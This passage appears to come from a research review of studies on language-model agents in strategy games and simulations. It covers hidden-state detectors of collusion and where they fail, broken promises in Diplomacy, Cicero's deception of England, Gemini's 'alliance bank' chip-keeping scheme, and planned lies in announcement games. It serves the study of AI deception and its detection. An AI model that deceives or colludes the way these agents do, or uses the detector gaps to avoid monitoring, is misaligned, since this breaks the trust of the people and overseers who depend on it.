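No one appears to have replicated this detector yet, and Berg and colleagues leave it to future work to test it on language models that exchange messages. They suggest using it to flag possible coalitions for closer inspection, not to establish collusion or intent. Other researchers have used different methods to study the hidden states of interacting models.

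In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of small models role-play social situations, including negotiations and everyday encounters. They tested how well a linear formula could predict one model's next hidden state from its partner's current one. The predictions were worse when one model only read the conversation, and when the researchers paired hidden states that were further apart in time. This suggests that the measure captures more than the shared text. However, the model that only read was also not told to reply, and this difference in the prompt could explain some of the drop. The study also had no third agent, so it could not test whether a pair treats an outsider differently.

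Research on human brains offers a useful control. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (2025) compared real pairs of people with randomly matched pairs. Brain activity aligned in both kinds of pair between 45 and 180 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, which reflects the shared stimulus. Only real pairs aligned after 200 milliseconds. A researcher could similarly compare agent A's hidden states from one run with agent B's from another run of the same scenario. Any remaining dependence would come from what the runs share, such as the prompts, and not from the agents' interaction.

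Two studies look directly for collusion, using the NARCBench benchmark. In each colluding run, some agents receive private instructions to work together against the group's task. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, on labelled examples from committee discussions, then tested the probes on blackjack games in which one player secretly signals the card count through table talk. For each of four models, their best method separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly. The probes only partly transferred to agents that colluded without being told to.

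The method in Molinari and Bettineschi's *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) is closer to Berg and colleagues' detector because it requires no labelled examples. It translates each agent's hidden states into a weighted list of words, then measures how much more two agents' lists have in common with each other than with the rest of the group's. The scores below, averaged across four models, give the probability that a random colluding run is scored as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

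| Setting | Without labelled examples | Probes trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Blackjack with secret signals | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Scenarios where agents have different roles | 0.52 | 0.73 |

In groups of four, Molinari and Bettineschi's method can show where the group divides but not which pair is colluding. It also fails when agents have different roles, probably because honest agents with related jobs share concepts that the others don't, though it had only one observation of each agent in those scenarios. Roles could cause problems for other detectors too, since *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that hidden states in a four-agent system reveal each agent's role almost perfectly.

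The high scores in the other settings leave the same doubt as the team labels. The colluding agents have read private instructions that the honest agents have not, so a detector could score well by recognizing which agents had read them, even if those agents then ignored the instructions. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare agents that follow the instructions with agents that receive the same instructions and refuse.

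## Whether language-model agents keep the alliances they announce

The simplest test of an announced alliance is whether its members do what they agreed to do. A member might have acted the same way without the promise, so the test also needs a baseline rate of how often a player takes that kind of action when it has promised nothing.

### Human players as a yardstick

People don't keep all their agreements in Diplomacy either. In the 140 online games that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed, human players upheld 8,344 of the 11,008 agreements that the detector found, or 76%.

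The 76% figure is a rough guide at best because the detector makes errors. If its precision was still 0.63, players may have kept every real agreement it detected, or only 62% of them if their orders happened to match all of the false detections. The detector also misses about half of all agreements, and if players broke all of those too, the true rate could be as low as 30%. These extremes are unlikely.

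The figure also counts units rather than pacts. If Germany and Austria agree on a joint attack and only Germany carries it out, their pact counts as one kept agreement and one broken one. If every pact involved two units, both sides kept their word in 52% to 76% of pacts.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not report a baseline for how often players would have carried out the agreed orders without an agreement. Random choice would give about 4%, since a unit has 26 legal orders on average, but this is too low because people often agree on moves that are obviously good. The detector already estimates how likely each order was before the conversation, so it could supply a better baseline. If the agreed orders had an average probability of 70% beforehand, players would have made most of these moves without talking, whereas an average of 20% would mean the agreements changed a great deal.

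Kulkarni and colleagues also tested what separates kept agreements from broken ones. For 7,434 agreements, they generated alternative orders for the same units and ranked all the options. Their score combines the value of an agreement to each player with each player's estimate of whether the other will honour it. The agreed orders ranked first for 74% of the kept agreements and 26% of the broken ones. A ranking based only on strategic value did not distinguish the two groups.

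This fits the idea that people keep a pact when they expect their partner to keep it. However, the estimate of what the partner will do comes from a model that is given the conversation and predicts the players' orders. The score may work mainly because it accurately predicts what each player was already going to do.

### Cicero's honesty and its broken agreements

Cicero, Meta's agent from 2022, is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how an agent can be honest in one sense and unreliable in another. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on human games, with a separate planning program. The planner picked moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* that they had trained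 Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

A message written this way could be truthful when Cicero sent it. But the planner kept revising its moves during the talks, and it could drop one that Cicero had already promised. An agent like this could describe its current plan accurately in every message and still break many of its promises.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, collected broken agreements from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. A change of plan could explain this broken agreement.

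Another case is harder to explain that way. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. Cicero had decided on the attack before reassuring England, so the case is evidence against the claim that it was honest, as well as against its reliability.

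Park and colleagues chose these cases because they were betrayals. The cases show that Cicero could break its promises, but not how often it did. Without a baseline, they also don't show whether its promises affected its moves at all.

Cicero's success is also weak evidence that it negotiates well or keeps its agreements. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players but was worse at persuasion, and the researchers attribute its victories mainly to its tactics. An agent that wins by moving its units well may not need its allies much.

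### Broken promises by four language models

Duffy and colleagues give the most detailed figures for off-the-shelf language models. Four models each played France in eight games, mainly against small models with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by game year 1925.

For each of the four types of promise, the table shows the percentage that each model broke, with that type's share of the model's promises in brackets. The overall rates for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are calculated from the other columns.

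| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 51.2% |

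Kimi K2 made far more promises about offence than the other models did, and models often break these. This explains only a small part of its high overall rate of broken promises. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but still broken each type as often as it did, it would have broken about 48% of them. The two models broke promises about offence and support at similar rates, but Kimi K2 broke promises about defence and neutrality more than twice as often as Gemini.

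Kimi K2 was also the most consistent of the four models from game to game. With only eight games per model, one or two unusual games could shift an average noticeably.

Duffy and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how often it broke promises. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they regard as larger than Kimi K2, had the lowest rate, while Kimi K2 had the highest. But Google has not published Gemini 2.5 Flash's size, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters in total, so Gemini may not be the larger model. Four models are also too few to reveal anything but a very strong relation.

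### Why some promises are easier to keep

All four models broke most of their offensive and support promises and kept most of the others. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models partly understand how much a promise would restrict their strategy, so they promise what they can easily deliver and break the most restrictive promises.

A simpler explanation is that these promises differ in how much they require. France can do almost anything except attack or help an attacker and still keep a promise to stay neutral. To keep a promise of support, it must write a specific order for a specific unit, and the judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise.

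The program also makes it harder to support other players. According to the order-writing instructions that Duffy and colleagues print in an appendix, the list of possible orders leaves out support for other powers' units, though the model can work these orders out for itself. In the main benchmark, the game rejected 6–14% of models' orders as invalid. Some models that broke a promise of support may therefore have tried to keep it but written the order incorrectly, or failed to find the right order.

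Geography probably matters too. The models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other players. Duffy and colleagues note that neighbours are both natural early allies and eventual competitors. France can also attack a neighbour at once but may take years to reach Turkey, so a promise not to attack Turkey is easy to keep for most of the game.

A baseline for how often the models act the same way without a promise would help with all of this. Duffy and colleagues use the term "baseline inconsistency rates", but they mean the overall rates of broken promises. Suppose Gemini leaves a given neighbour alone in 90% of the turns in which it has promised that neighbour nothing. The neighbour would then learn nothing from Gemini's neutrality promises, which it also keeps 90% of the time.

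Support promises could be much more informative. Kimi K2 kept 28% of them. If it supports a given neighbour's units in only 2% of turns without a promise, its support is fourteen times as likely after a promise. The 2% is invented, but the published figures don't rule out that the promises models break most often are the ones that change their behaviour most.

### Are the models less reliable than people?

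Language models broke 35–51% of their promises in Duffy and colleagues' study, and people broke about 24% of the agreements in Kulkarni and colleagues' sample. These rates don't show that language models are less reliable than people, because the two studies counted different things. Kulkarni and colleagues checked whether particular units carried out particular orders, while the judge in Duffy and colleagues' study looked for promises in a broader sense, including vague statements about cooperation. Each study's detection method also makes its own errors.

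People and models also had different incentives. The models had instructions to pursue "world domination" and expand aggressively, and the prompt they received when writing orders required at least 18 supply centres. Human allies can agree to share a draw, but a model that follows these instructions has to turn on its allies if they hold centres it needs. A fair comparison would put people and models in the same games, with the same instructions, and use the same method to identify the promises both make.

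One case study in the appendix shows how one-sided a pact between models can be. Kimi K2 played Turkey, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself. On the next turn, Russia secured Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara as well. Kimi K2 kept asking for cooperation, lost its last centre in 1905, and then shared intelligence with the player that had eliminated it.

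Duffy and colleagues contrast this with the game in which Kimi K2, as France, threatened and later invaded a weaker model's Italy. They argue that Kimi K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. They may be right, but the two games also differed in country and position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the opponent's effect. Researchers could test this by replaying the Turkish position with a weaker model as Russia and giving that model o3's messages to send.

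### Did negotiated ties hold o3 back?

Comparing games that the same models played with and without messages is a more indirect way to look for real alliances. In the standard benchmark, o3 was on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations held o3 back by making it less likely to take territory from its allies.

o3 and Kimi K2 also played the same benchmark without negotiation. A model's score is roughly the number of years it survives plus the supply centres it holds, with a bonus for an early win. o3 beat Kimi K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79).

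Duffy and colleagues don't test whether the lead itself changed, which is the important question, so this result supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. The lead was 2.45 points larger without messages, but the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 for this difference. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance if messages had no effect on the lead.

Even a clear change would have several explanations. Negotiation might have restrained o3 or helped Kimi K2, or o3 might be better at tactics than at using what it learns from messages. Showing that friendship restrained o3 would require comparing how often it attacked vulnerable neighbours it called allies with how often it attacked equally vulnerable neighbours in games without messages.

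The models' relationship labels suggest that any such restraint weakens over time. As models gained supply centres, they generally rated the other powers less friendly, though Claude Opus 4 was an exception. The ratings they received from those powers stayed closer to neutral. A small power might therefore still think it was on reasonable terms with a large one that already regarded it as an enemy. Because these are labels, not orders, they don't show when the attacks began.

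### The "alliance bank" in So Long Sucker

Diplomacy allows allies to finish together, but So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, has only one winner, so every alliance has to end. Four players start with chips of different colours and take turns playing them onto piles. A player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must get some from the others or drop out, and the last player left wins.

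*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), a self-published article on the game's website, reports on 162 games between language models. The developers ran the games in January 2026, using Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The models made 15,736 decisions and sent 4,768 messages.

The article's best-known example is a scheme in which Gemini offered to hold another player's chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then declared the bank closed and kept the chips. The article describes this as a pattern across games and illustrates each stage with a quotation.

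The developers counted phrases, not deposits or repayments. "Alliance bank" appeared 23 times in games against other models, but the article doesn't show how many separate schemes these mentions came from, how many chips the other players handed over, or whether Gemini ever returned any. The developers also counted 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public statements, but neither count measures how often models kept their promises.

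The count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" is even less informative. It is the total number of uses of four expressions: "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). A player who has just kept a promise might well say "as promised", and telling another player to look at the board is fair if that player has misread it. Someone would have to read each message alongside the state of the game to know which uses were deceptive.

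In 16 of the 162 games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never mentioned an alliance bank but mentioned "rotation", an arrangement for taking turns, 377 times, compared with 12 in Gemini's games against other models. The developers conclude that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker players.

The striking change in language is weaker evidence than it seems, because four copies of a model produce more of that model's favourite phrases than one copy does, and each can pick up wording from the others. The developers also note that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four identical players would be expected to do that whether they cooperated or constantly betrayed each other. A better measure would be how often a copy broke the rotation when it could gain by doing so.

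The win rates may also be unreliable. The article reports that Gemini won 90% of the longest games, which start with seven chips per player, and GPT-OSS won 10%. A later article with the same main title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), reports 70% and 20% for the AI-only games and does not explain the change. The later article's win rates for all four models are multiples of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten games.

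The later article adds 605 games in which one human played against three models. Humans won 88.4% of these games, and the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times. In a count of actions that bears on coalitions, models that captured a pile and chose whom to hurt picked another model 86% of the time and the human 14% of the time.

As a crude baseline for this count, a model choosing at random among its opponents, two models and one person, would have picked a model about 67% of the time. The models seem to have attacked each other more often than that, which is the opposite of what a coalition against the human would do. A more careful baseline would account for which players were still in the game and whose chips were in each pile.

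Neither article has a baseline for promises. The baseline would be how often Gemini gives chips to players it has promised nothing, which could be compared with how often it repays its "depositors". Without both numbers, the bank shows a betrayal but not how often Gemini's alliances hold.

### Gifts and attacks in a simulated community

The rules of these games reward betrayal. Alliances might be more likely to last in a community whose members can all survive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Human Values Matter*, 2026) built such a community with 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each agent works at one of three factories and uses about one unit of resources a day. It starts with enough for about a week and dies if it runs out.

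Agents can send messages, give each other resources, and attack. If A holds $r_A$ units and B holds $r_B$, an attack by A succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An attack has a 50% chance of succeeding when the two agents have equal resources, and an 88% chance when the attacker has two units more than its victim. A successful attack removes the victim from the community and gives the attacker everything it owned. Under the rules, a failed attack has no direct effect, so the temptation to attack is strong.

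The researchers prompted agents to value or reject things such as benevolence, power and tradition. One logged exchange shows an alliance that agents both stated and enacted. In a community told to value benevolence, one agent asked another for help, and the other gave it resources and proposed that they support each other.

Agents prompted to reject benevolence could use messages to hide a planned attack. One agent chose a weaker agent as a target, sent it messages that hid this intention, and then attacked. In another case, an agent threatened another to get resources and attacked soon after it refused, so the attacker's actions roughly matched what it had announced.

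In another logged message, one agent invites another to join forces for a "guaranteed attack". Under the published rule, only the attacker's and victim's resources affect the chance of success, so a second attacker doesn't add to the first one's strength. The partner could help by giving the attacker resources beforehand or by launching its own attack. To check whether this alliance was real, an analyst would therefore have to look for gifts before the attack as well as two attacks on the same day.

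Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label betrayal, deception and five other behaviours in the logs. The frequency of betrayal had a correlation of 0.87 with the prompt to value power and −0.87 with the prompt to reject it. This shows that prompts can make agents betray their allies more or less often, which is less surprising given how the prompts are worded. The prompt for rejecting benevolence describes an agent "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being", so betrayal under it is close to following instructions. The researchers stress, however, that they gave agents no instructions beyond their values.

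These frequencies are also per action, not per promise, so a community in which agents make many pacts and break a few could have the same betrayal rate as one in which they make few pacts and break them all. The study's control condition, in which agents received no value prompt, provides a baseline for the effect of the prompts, but it doesn't show how often agents attack someone they have promised to support compared with someone they have promised nothing.

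### Newer models and a direct test of promises

The rates of broken promises above come from models released by the middle of 2025. The community simulation used GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newest model in the So Long Sucker games, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025. None of these figures covers a model released in 2026. Newer models may be better both at writing the support orders they promise and at spotting when a betrayal would benefit them, so it isn't clear whether the rates would rise or fall.

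Comparing turns with and without a promise in existing game logs could provide a baseline for current models, but agents probably make promises when they already want to cooperate. For example, France may promise Italy peace because it is busy fighting England, and it would have left Italy alone anyway. The comparison would then attribute the peace to the promise when the war with England caused it.

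Replaying a saved position avoids this problem. Suppose France has just promised to leave Italy alone. A researcher could have the model playing France write its orders 120 times with the promise in the record and 120 times with the promise deleted from both the messages and France's notes. The difference in how often France attacks Italy is the effect of the promise in that position. With this many replays, the margin of error is at most about 13 percentage points. Duffy and colleagues ran experiments with 120 replays for less than $10, although the largest models cost considerably more.

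## Why announcements and actions come apart

Suppose agent A promises to send agent B two units of food next round, and B receives nothing. A may have planned all along to keep the food. It may have meant to send it but changed its mind when agent C threatened to attack. It may have tried to send it but written a command that the program rejected. Or A may have meant "two units if I can spare them", while B understood an unconditional promise. Each case adds one to a count of broken promises, but only the first shows that A never intended to help B.

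### Telling the causes apart

Suppose agent A makes a promise, then breaks it after agent C makes a threat. To show that A planned to deceive, a researcher needs a private plan that A wrote before promising. A's later explanation is weaker evidence, because A can make it up. If the plan matches the promise and A learns something new before acting, A probably changed its mind. Replaying the round without C's threat would show whether the threat was the reason.

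Different readings of a promise are harder to detect because both agents may miss them. Researchers can copy the game right after the promise and ask A and B separately, in the copy, which move would fulfil it. This keeps the question from influencing the real game. If the answers differ, the count relies on an agreement that A and B never had.

The program's log shows whether A tried to keep its promise and failed. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy benchmark, the game rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid, and some of these may have been failed attempts to keep a promise.

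Rejected orders probably don't explain most of the broken promises there. A model that tried to keep every promise of support but got 14% of the orders wrong would break 14% of these promises, whereas the models broke 66–76%. But orders to support another player's unit may fail more often than other orders, so an analyst should still check the rejected ones.

### A private plan, an announcement, then an action

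*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly rules out inability by having agents choose each action from a short list. Groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan. The agents then announce their intended actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements. Once all the announcements are visible, each agent privately chooses what to do. After the round, the agents learn what everyone did and rate how far they trust each other. They see their own ratings when they write their next plan.

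One of the six games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to its share of the bill, so a diner always does better by switching. But if everyone switches, each diner ends up with 2 instead of 3.

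The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of these breaks that Shi and colleagues classed as planned. Each model played each game 20 times, which gives 1,000 announcements per cell.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
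| **El Farol Bar:** going out pays only if at most two of the five go | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma:** someone must give up a small gain, or all lose heavily | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons:** a lake collapses if the group takes too many fish | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.1% (27.7%) |
| **Public Goods:** a shared pool grows by half, then everyone gets an equal part | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
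| **Weakest Link:** effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (none) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

Across all 18 cells, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and 79% of these breaks count as planned. None of the models has a stable rate of honesty. Claude kept its word every time in Weakest Link and broke it most of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. (The paper's text puts the planned share for GPT-5.2 in El Farol above 96%, but its detailed results give 32%.)

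### What counts as planned

A break counts as planned if the agent announced something other than the action in its private plan. Under this rule, a change of mind can be counted as a lie. An agent hears other announcements before making its own, so it may drop its plan, honestly announce a new one, and stick to it. In 22% of cases in El Farol, Claude announced something other than its plan and then did what it had announced. Shi and colleagues call this pattern "intended deceptive", but it could just as well be an honest revision, because the best choice in El Farol depends on how many others go out. Recording the planned announcement separately from the planned action would help distinguish deception from honest revision.

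The rule can also miss a plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 usually announced what it had planned, and almost all of its broken announcements came from changes at the last stage. Shi (2026) explains in his master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, that GPT-5.2 sincerely announced that it would volunteer, then backed out when it saw that others had volunteered too. But the planning prompt also includes a question about how agents will react to the announcements. An agent that wrote "I'll volunteer unless somebody else does" would have planned to back out, but the rule would still class its withdrawal as impulsive.

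Backing out is risky when several agents do it at once, because everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. GPT-5.2's average payoff of −0.73 implies that nobody volunteered in 15% to 26% of rounds. Agents can therefore let each other down badly without any of them planning to.

### Broken announcements that help, and honest ones that don't

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama acted against their announcements about equally often but ordered opposite dishes. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 per round. Llama announced it would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, and its groups earned 2.99. Each time a Llama agent ordered the cheap dish, it gave up 3.8 and saved each of the other four agents 1.2.

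*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies single-round games and classifies broken announcements as strategic, selfish, altruistic or sabotaging, based on their effect on the agent and on the group. Llama's cheap orders would presumably count as altruistic, and it would be strange to treat them as betrayals.

Agents can also break fewer announcements without cooperating more. In Public Goods, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into the pool. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%. The group's average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate contributions from payoffs. By the last round, Claude had begun to cooperate, contributing about 2.1 tokens on average. GPT-5.2 was contributing about 0.06 and had mostly become honest about contributing nothing.

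### When models take announcements differently

Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned only 0.02, while they earned 2.62 each. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcements. Shi and colleagues explain Llama's lower earnings by arguing that it treats an announcement as something to coordinate around, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk.

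This fits the games with GPT-5.2 fairly well. The payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 nearly always ordered the expensive dish, and it broke 79% of its announcements, so it must usually have announced the cheap one. Llama's payoff implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds.

Claude also ordered the expensive dish almost every time but broke only 14% of its announcements, so it usually told the others what it was going to do. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds. Misplaced trust in Claude's announcements probably explains only part of this. Llama may also have a habit of ordering the cheap dish, since it did so in nearly every round when playing with copies of itself. Replaying one round with the same history but different announcements would separate the effect of trust from the effect of habit.

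El Farol offers a clearer case of mismatched readings. Groups of Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar, then stayed at home. When one Claude agent joined four of them and announced last, it averaged 8.55 per round, against about 0.04 for each Llama agent. To earn that much, Claude must have gone to the bar in most rounds despite the announcements. (The paper's text describes the gaps in this game as smaller than 0.40, but its table of payoffs includes this one.)

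The agents' trust ratings don't identify allies either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both always ordered the expensive dish. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they were announcing their real choices, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. The prompt defines a score of 5 as "reliably follows through", so the agents were right to raise their ratings once their announcements became accurate, even though neither had started to cooperate.

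### Does asking for a plan produce planned lies?

In Shi's thesis, by contrast, nine models broke over half of their announcements in single-round games where the experimenters assigned the announcements and nobody asked for a plan. A model judge then scored 20,428 cases by how far the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the break. For most models, the judge found that in the majority of cases the agent either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without recognizing the break.

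Shi argues that agents plan more lies when they write their own announcements and have a separate planning stage. The prompt in the ten-round games has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may encourage the agent to consider giving different answers.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would still plan to deceive without this structure. Their agents, running on GPT-5.4, gathered resources in a simulation and wrote freely to each other, with no prompts about deception or strategy. The agents' goals were aligned in some groups, competing in some, and mixed in others. The experiment produced 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

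The aligned agents had the highest share of deceptive messages, at 28.65%, compared with 21.65% for the competitive agents and 19.31% in the mixed groups. Fabrication increased two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement's resources ran down.

Aligned agents had planned the deception in about 19% of the rounds where it occurred, compared with about 80% for competitive agents. Some of the aligned agents' unplanned deception may have been mistakes, since an agent has little to gain from misleading others who share its goals. In 61–93% of the rounds with planned deception, depending on the group, the agent withheld information and sent no deceptive message.

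These results suggest that the communication setup affects the kind of deceit researchers observe. They don't isolate the effect of the planning stage, because the model, the game and the agents' goals also changed. A direct test would run the Diner's Dilemma on the same model with and without the request for a plan.

### Deception per message and per opportunity

The competitive agents in the resource game also sent fewer messages and hoarded resources. A rate per message ignores this silence, whereas a rate per opportunity counts every chance to send a message, including those the agent didn't take:

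$$\frac{\text{deceptive messages}}{\text{opportunities}} = \frac{\text{messages}}{\text{opportunities}} \times \frac{\text{deceptive messages}}{\text{messages}}$$

The two rates can rank groups in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| Group | Opportunities | Messages | Deceptive messages | Per message | Per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 100 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 27% |
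| Quiet | 100 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8% |

A message from the quiet group is more likely to be false, but the talkative group sends more than three times as many false messages.

In Shi and colleagues' resource game, the aligned agents were more deceptive than the competitive ones by both measures, but the gap was much larger per opportunity (Cohen's d of 2.22) than per message (0.65). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

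Both rates understate how uncooperative the competitive agents were, because neither counts information the agents withheld. If agent A finds food and doesn't tell its ally B, the message log contains no lie. To detect the omission, a researcher needs a record of what A knew at the time and whether B could have used it.

The same choice arises with promises. An agent that makes one promise in twenty turns and breaks it has a broken-promise rate of 100%, but it has misled its partner only once. An agent that makes a promise on each of the twenty turns and breaks a quarter of them has a rate of 25%, but it has misled its partner five times.

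### Can talk change what agents do?

There is some evidence that agents behave differently when they can talk to each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each agent does best by attacking while the other holds back, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Without messages, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. With public, non-binding messages, 42.5% did, a difference of 22.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15 points.

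Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, with or without messages, and agents could read each other's messages only from the following period onwards. The difference in attacks with and without messages must therefore come mostly from something other than reading them, such as knowing that communication was possible or having to write a public message alongside the action. An agent that has just written "I will not attack" may be more inclined to hold back. A researcher could test this by telling agents that their messages are public and then not delivering them.

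*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player Stag Hunt in which agents read each other's messages before they act. Hunting a hare always earns a player 3, while hunting the stag earns 10 if all four players do it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player broadcasts a single word. In earlier work that the paper builds on, adding this step raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. This roughly fits Farrell and Rabin's argument, because a player who intends to hunt the stag has every reason to say so.

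El Mir and colleagues then made one of the four agents always broadcast "stag" but hunt a hare. In the first round, the other agents chose the stag 98% of the time. That rate fell to 43% in the second round and stayed between 27% and 43% after that. Without this agent, the rate never fell below 85%.

The agents that kept hunting the stag could not succeed, because the liar hunted a hare every time. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 made most of these stag choices and earned an average of 0.45 per round. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 hunted only hares after the first betrayal and earned 2.42.

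El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents detected the betrayal within a round and that many failed to adapt. In their analysis of the agents' reasoning, however, models that switched to hares mentioned the betrayal in 88–92% of their texts, while Qwen and Llama mentioned it in only 16–21% and mostly wrote about the need to coordinate. Qwen and Llama could see the liar's past choices but may not have given them much weight.

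A player that hunts the stag alone doesn't benefit the others, who each still get 3 for a hare, so the models' persistence isn't evidence of loyalty either. Persistence can also vary within the same model depending on the number of players. GPT-4o switched permanently in every trial with four players, but in only 5 of 16 with six. Most of the models tested are fairly old.

Agents' beliefs about the channel also affect their actions. When El Mir and colleagues told agents that each could see only two of the other three players' messages, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted it in every round. However, the second prompt also left out the number of players, which could account for part of the difference.

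### Making past honesty visible

Agents might keep their word more often if others could see their record. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a game where agents build industry and armies, attack their neighbours, and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Agents can declare their next attack, and in some versions they see how consistently each neighbour's past actions matched its declarations.

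Agents with access to these records depleted the biosphere less. But the fall in lying that Bhandary and colleagues report came from telling agents how much of the biosphere was left, so visible reputations may have reduced depletion without making agents more honest. The experimenters also told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

Only some of the lies were betrayals. Agents sometimes lied without permission, and permission to lie mainly increased bluffs and diversions rather than direct backstabbing. An agent that announces an attack and never launches it has not done what it said, but the agent it threatened is better off. A reputation score based only on consistency would penalize this agent just as much as one that promised peace and then attacked.

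### Is a private plan evidence of intention?

Several of these findings depend on reading what agents write in private. But a private plan is also text generated by the model, and it may not describe the process that produces the action. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the planning in their results as self-reported.

A second problem with their design is that the program shows each agent its plan again before the agent announces and before it acts. An agent that has written "I'll announce the cheap dish but order the expensive one" rereads this just before ordering. The plan may therefore predict the action partly because the agent is following its own notes.

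A defender of private plans can answer that this is also how intentions work. If A keeps the food because it reads in its notes that it meant to, the plan helped cause the broken promise, whether or not it describes what happens inside the model. Plans can also be useful simply as predictions. In games with two possible actions, Shi and colleagues' results show how often the final action matched the plan and how often it matched the announcement:

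| Game | GPT-5.2: plan / announcement | Claude Opus 4.6: plan / announcement | Llama 4 Maverick: plan / announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% / 3.3% | 99.5% / 73.3% | 99.4% / 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% / 50.7% | 68.4% / 63.4% | 100% / 1.4% |
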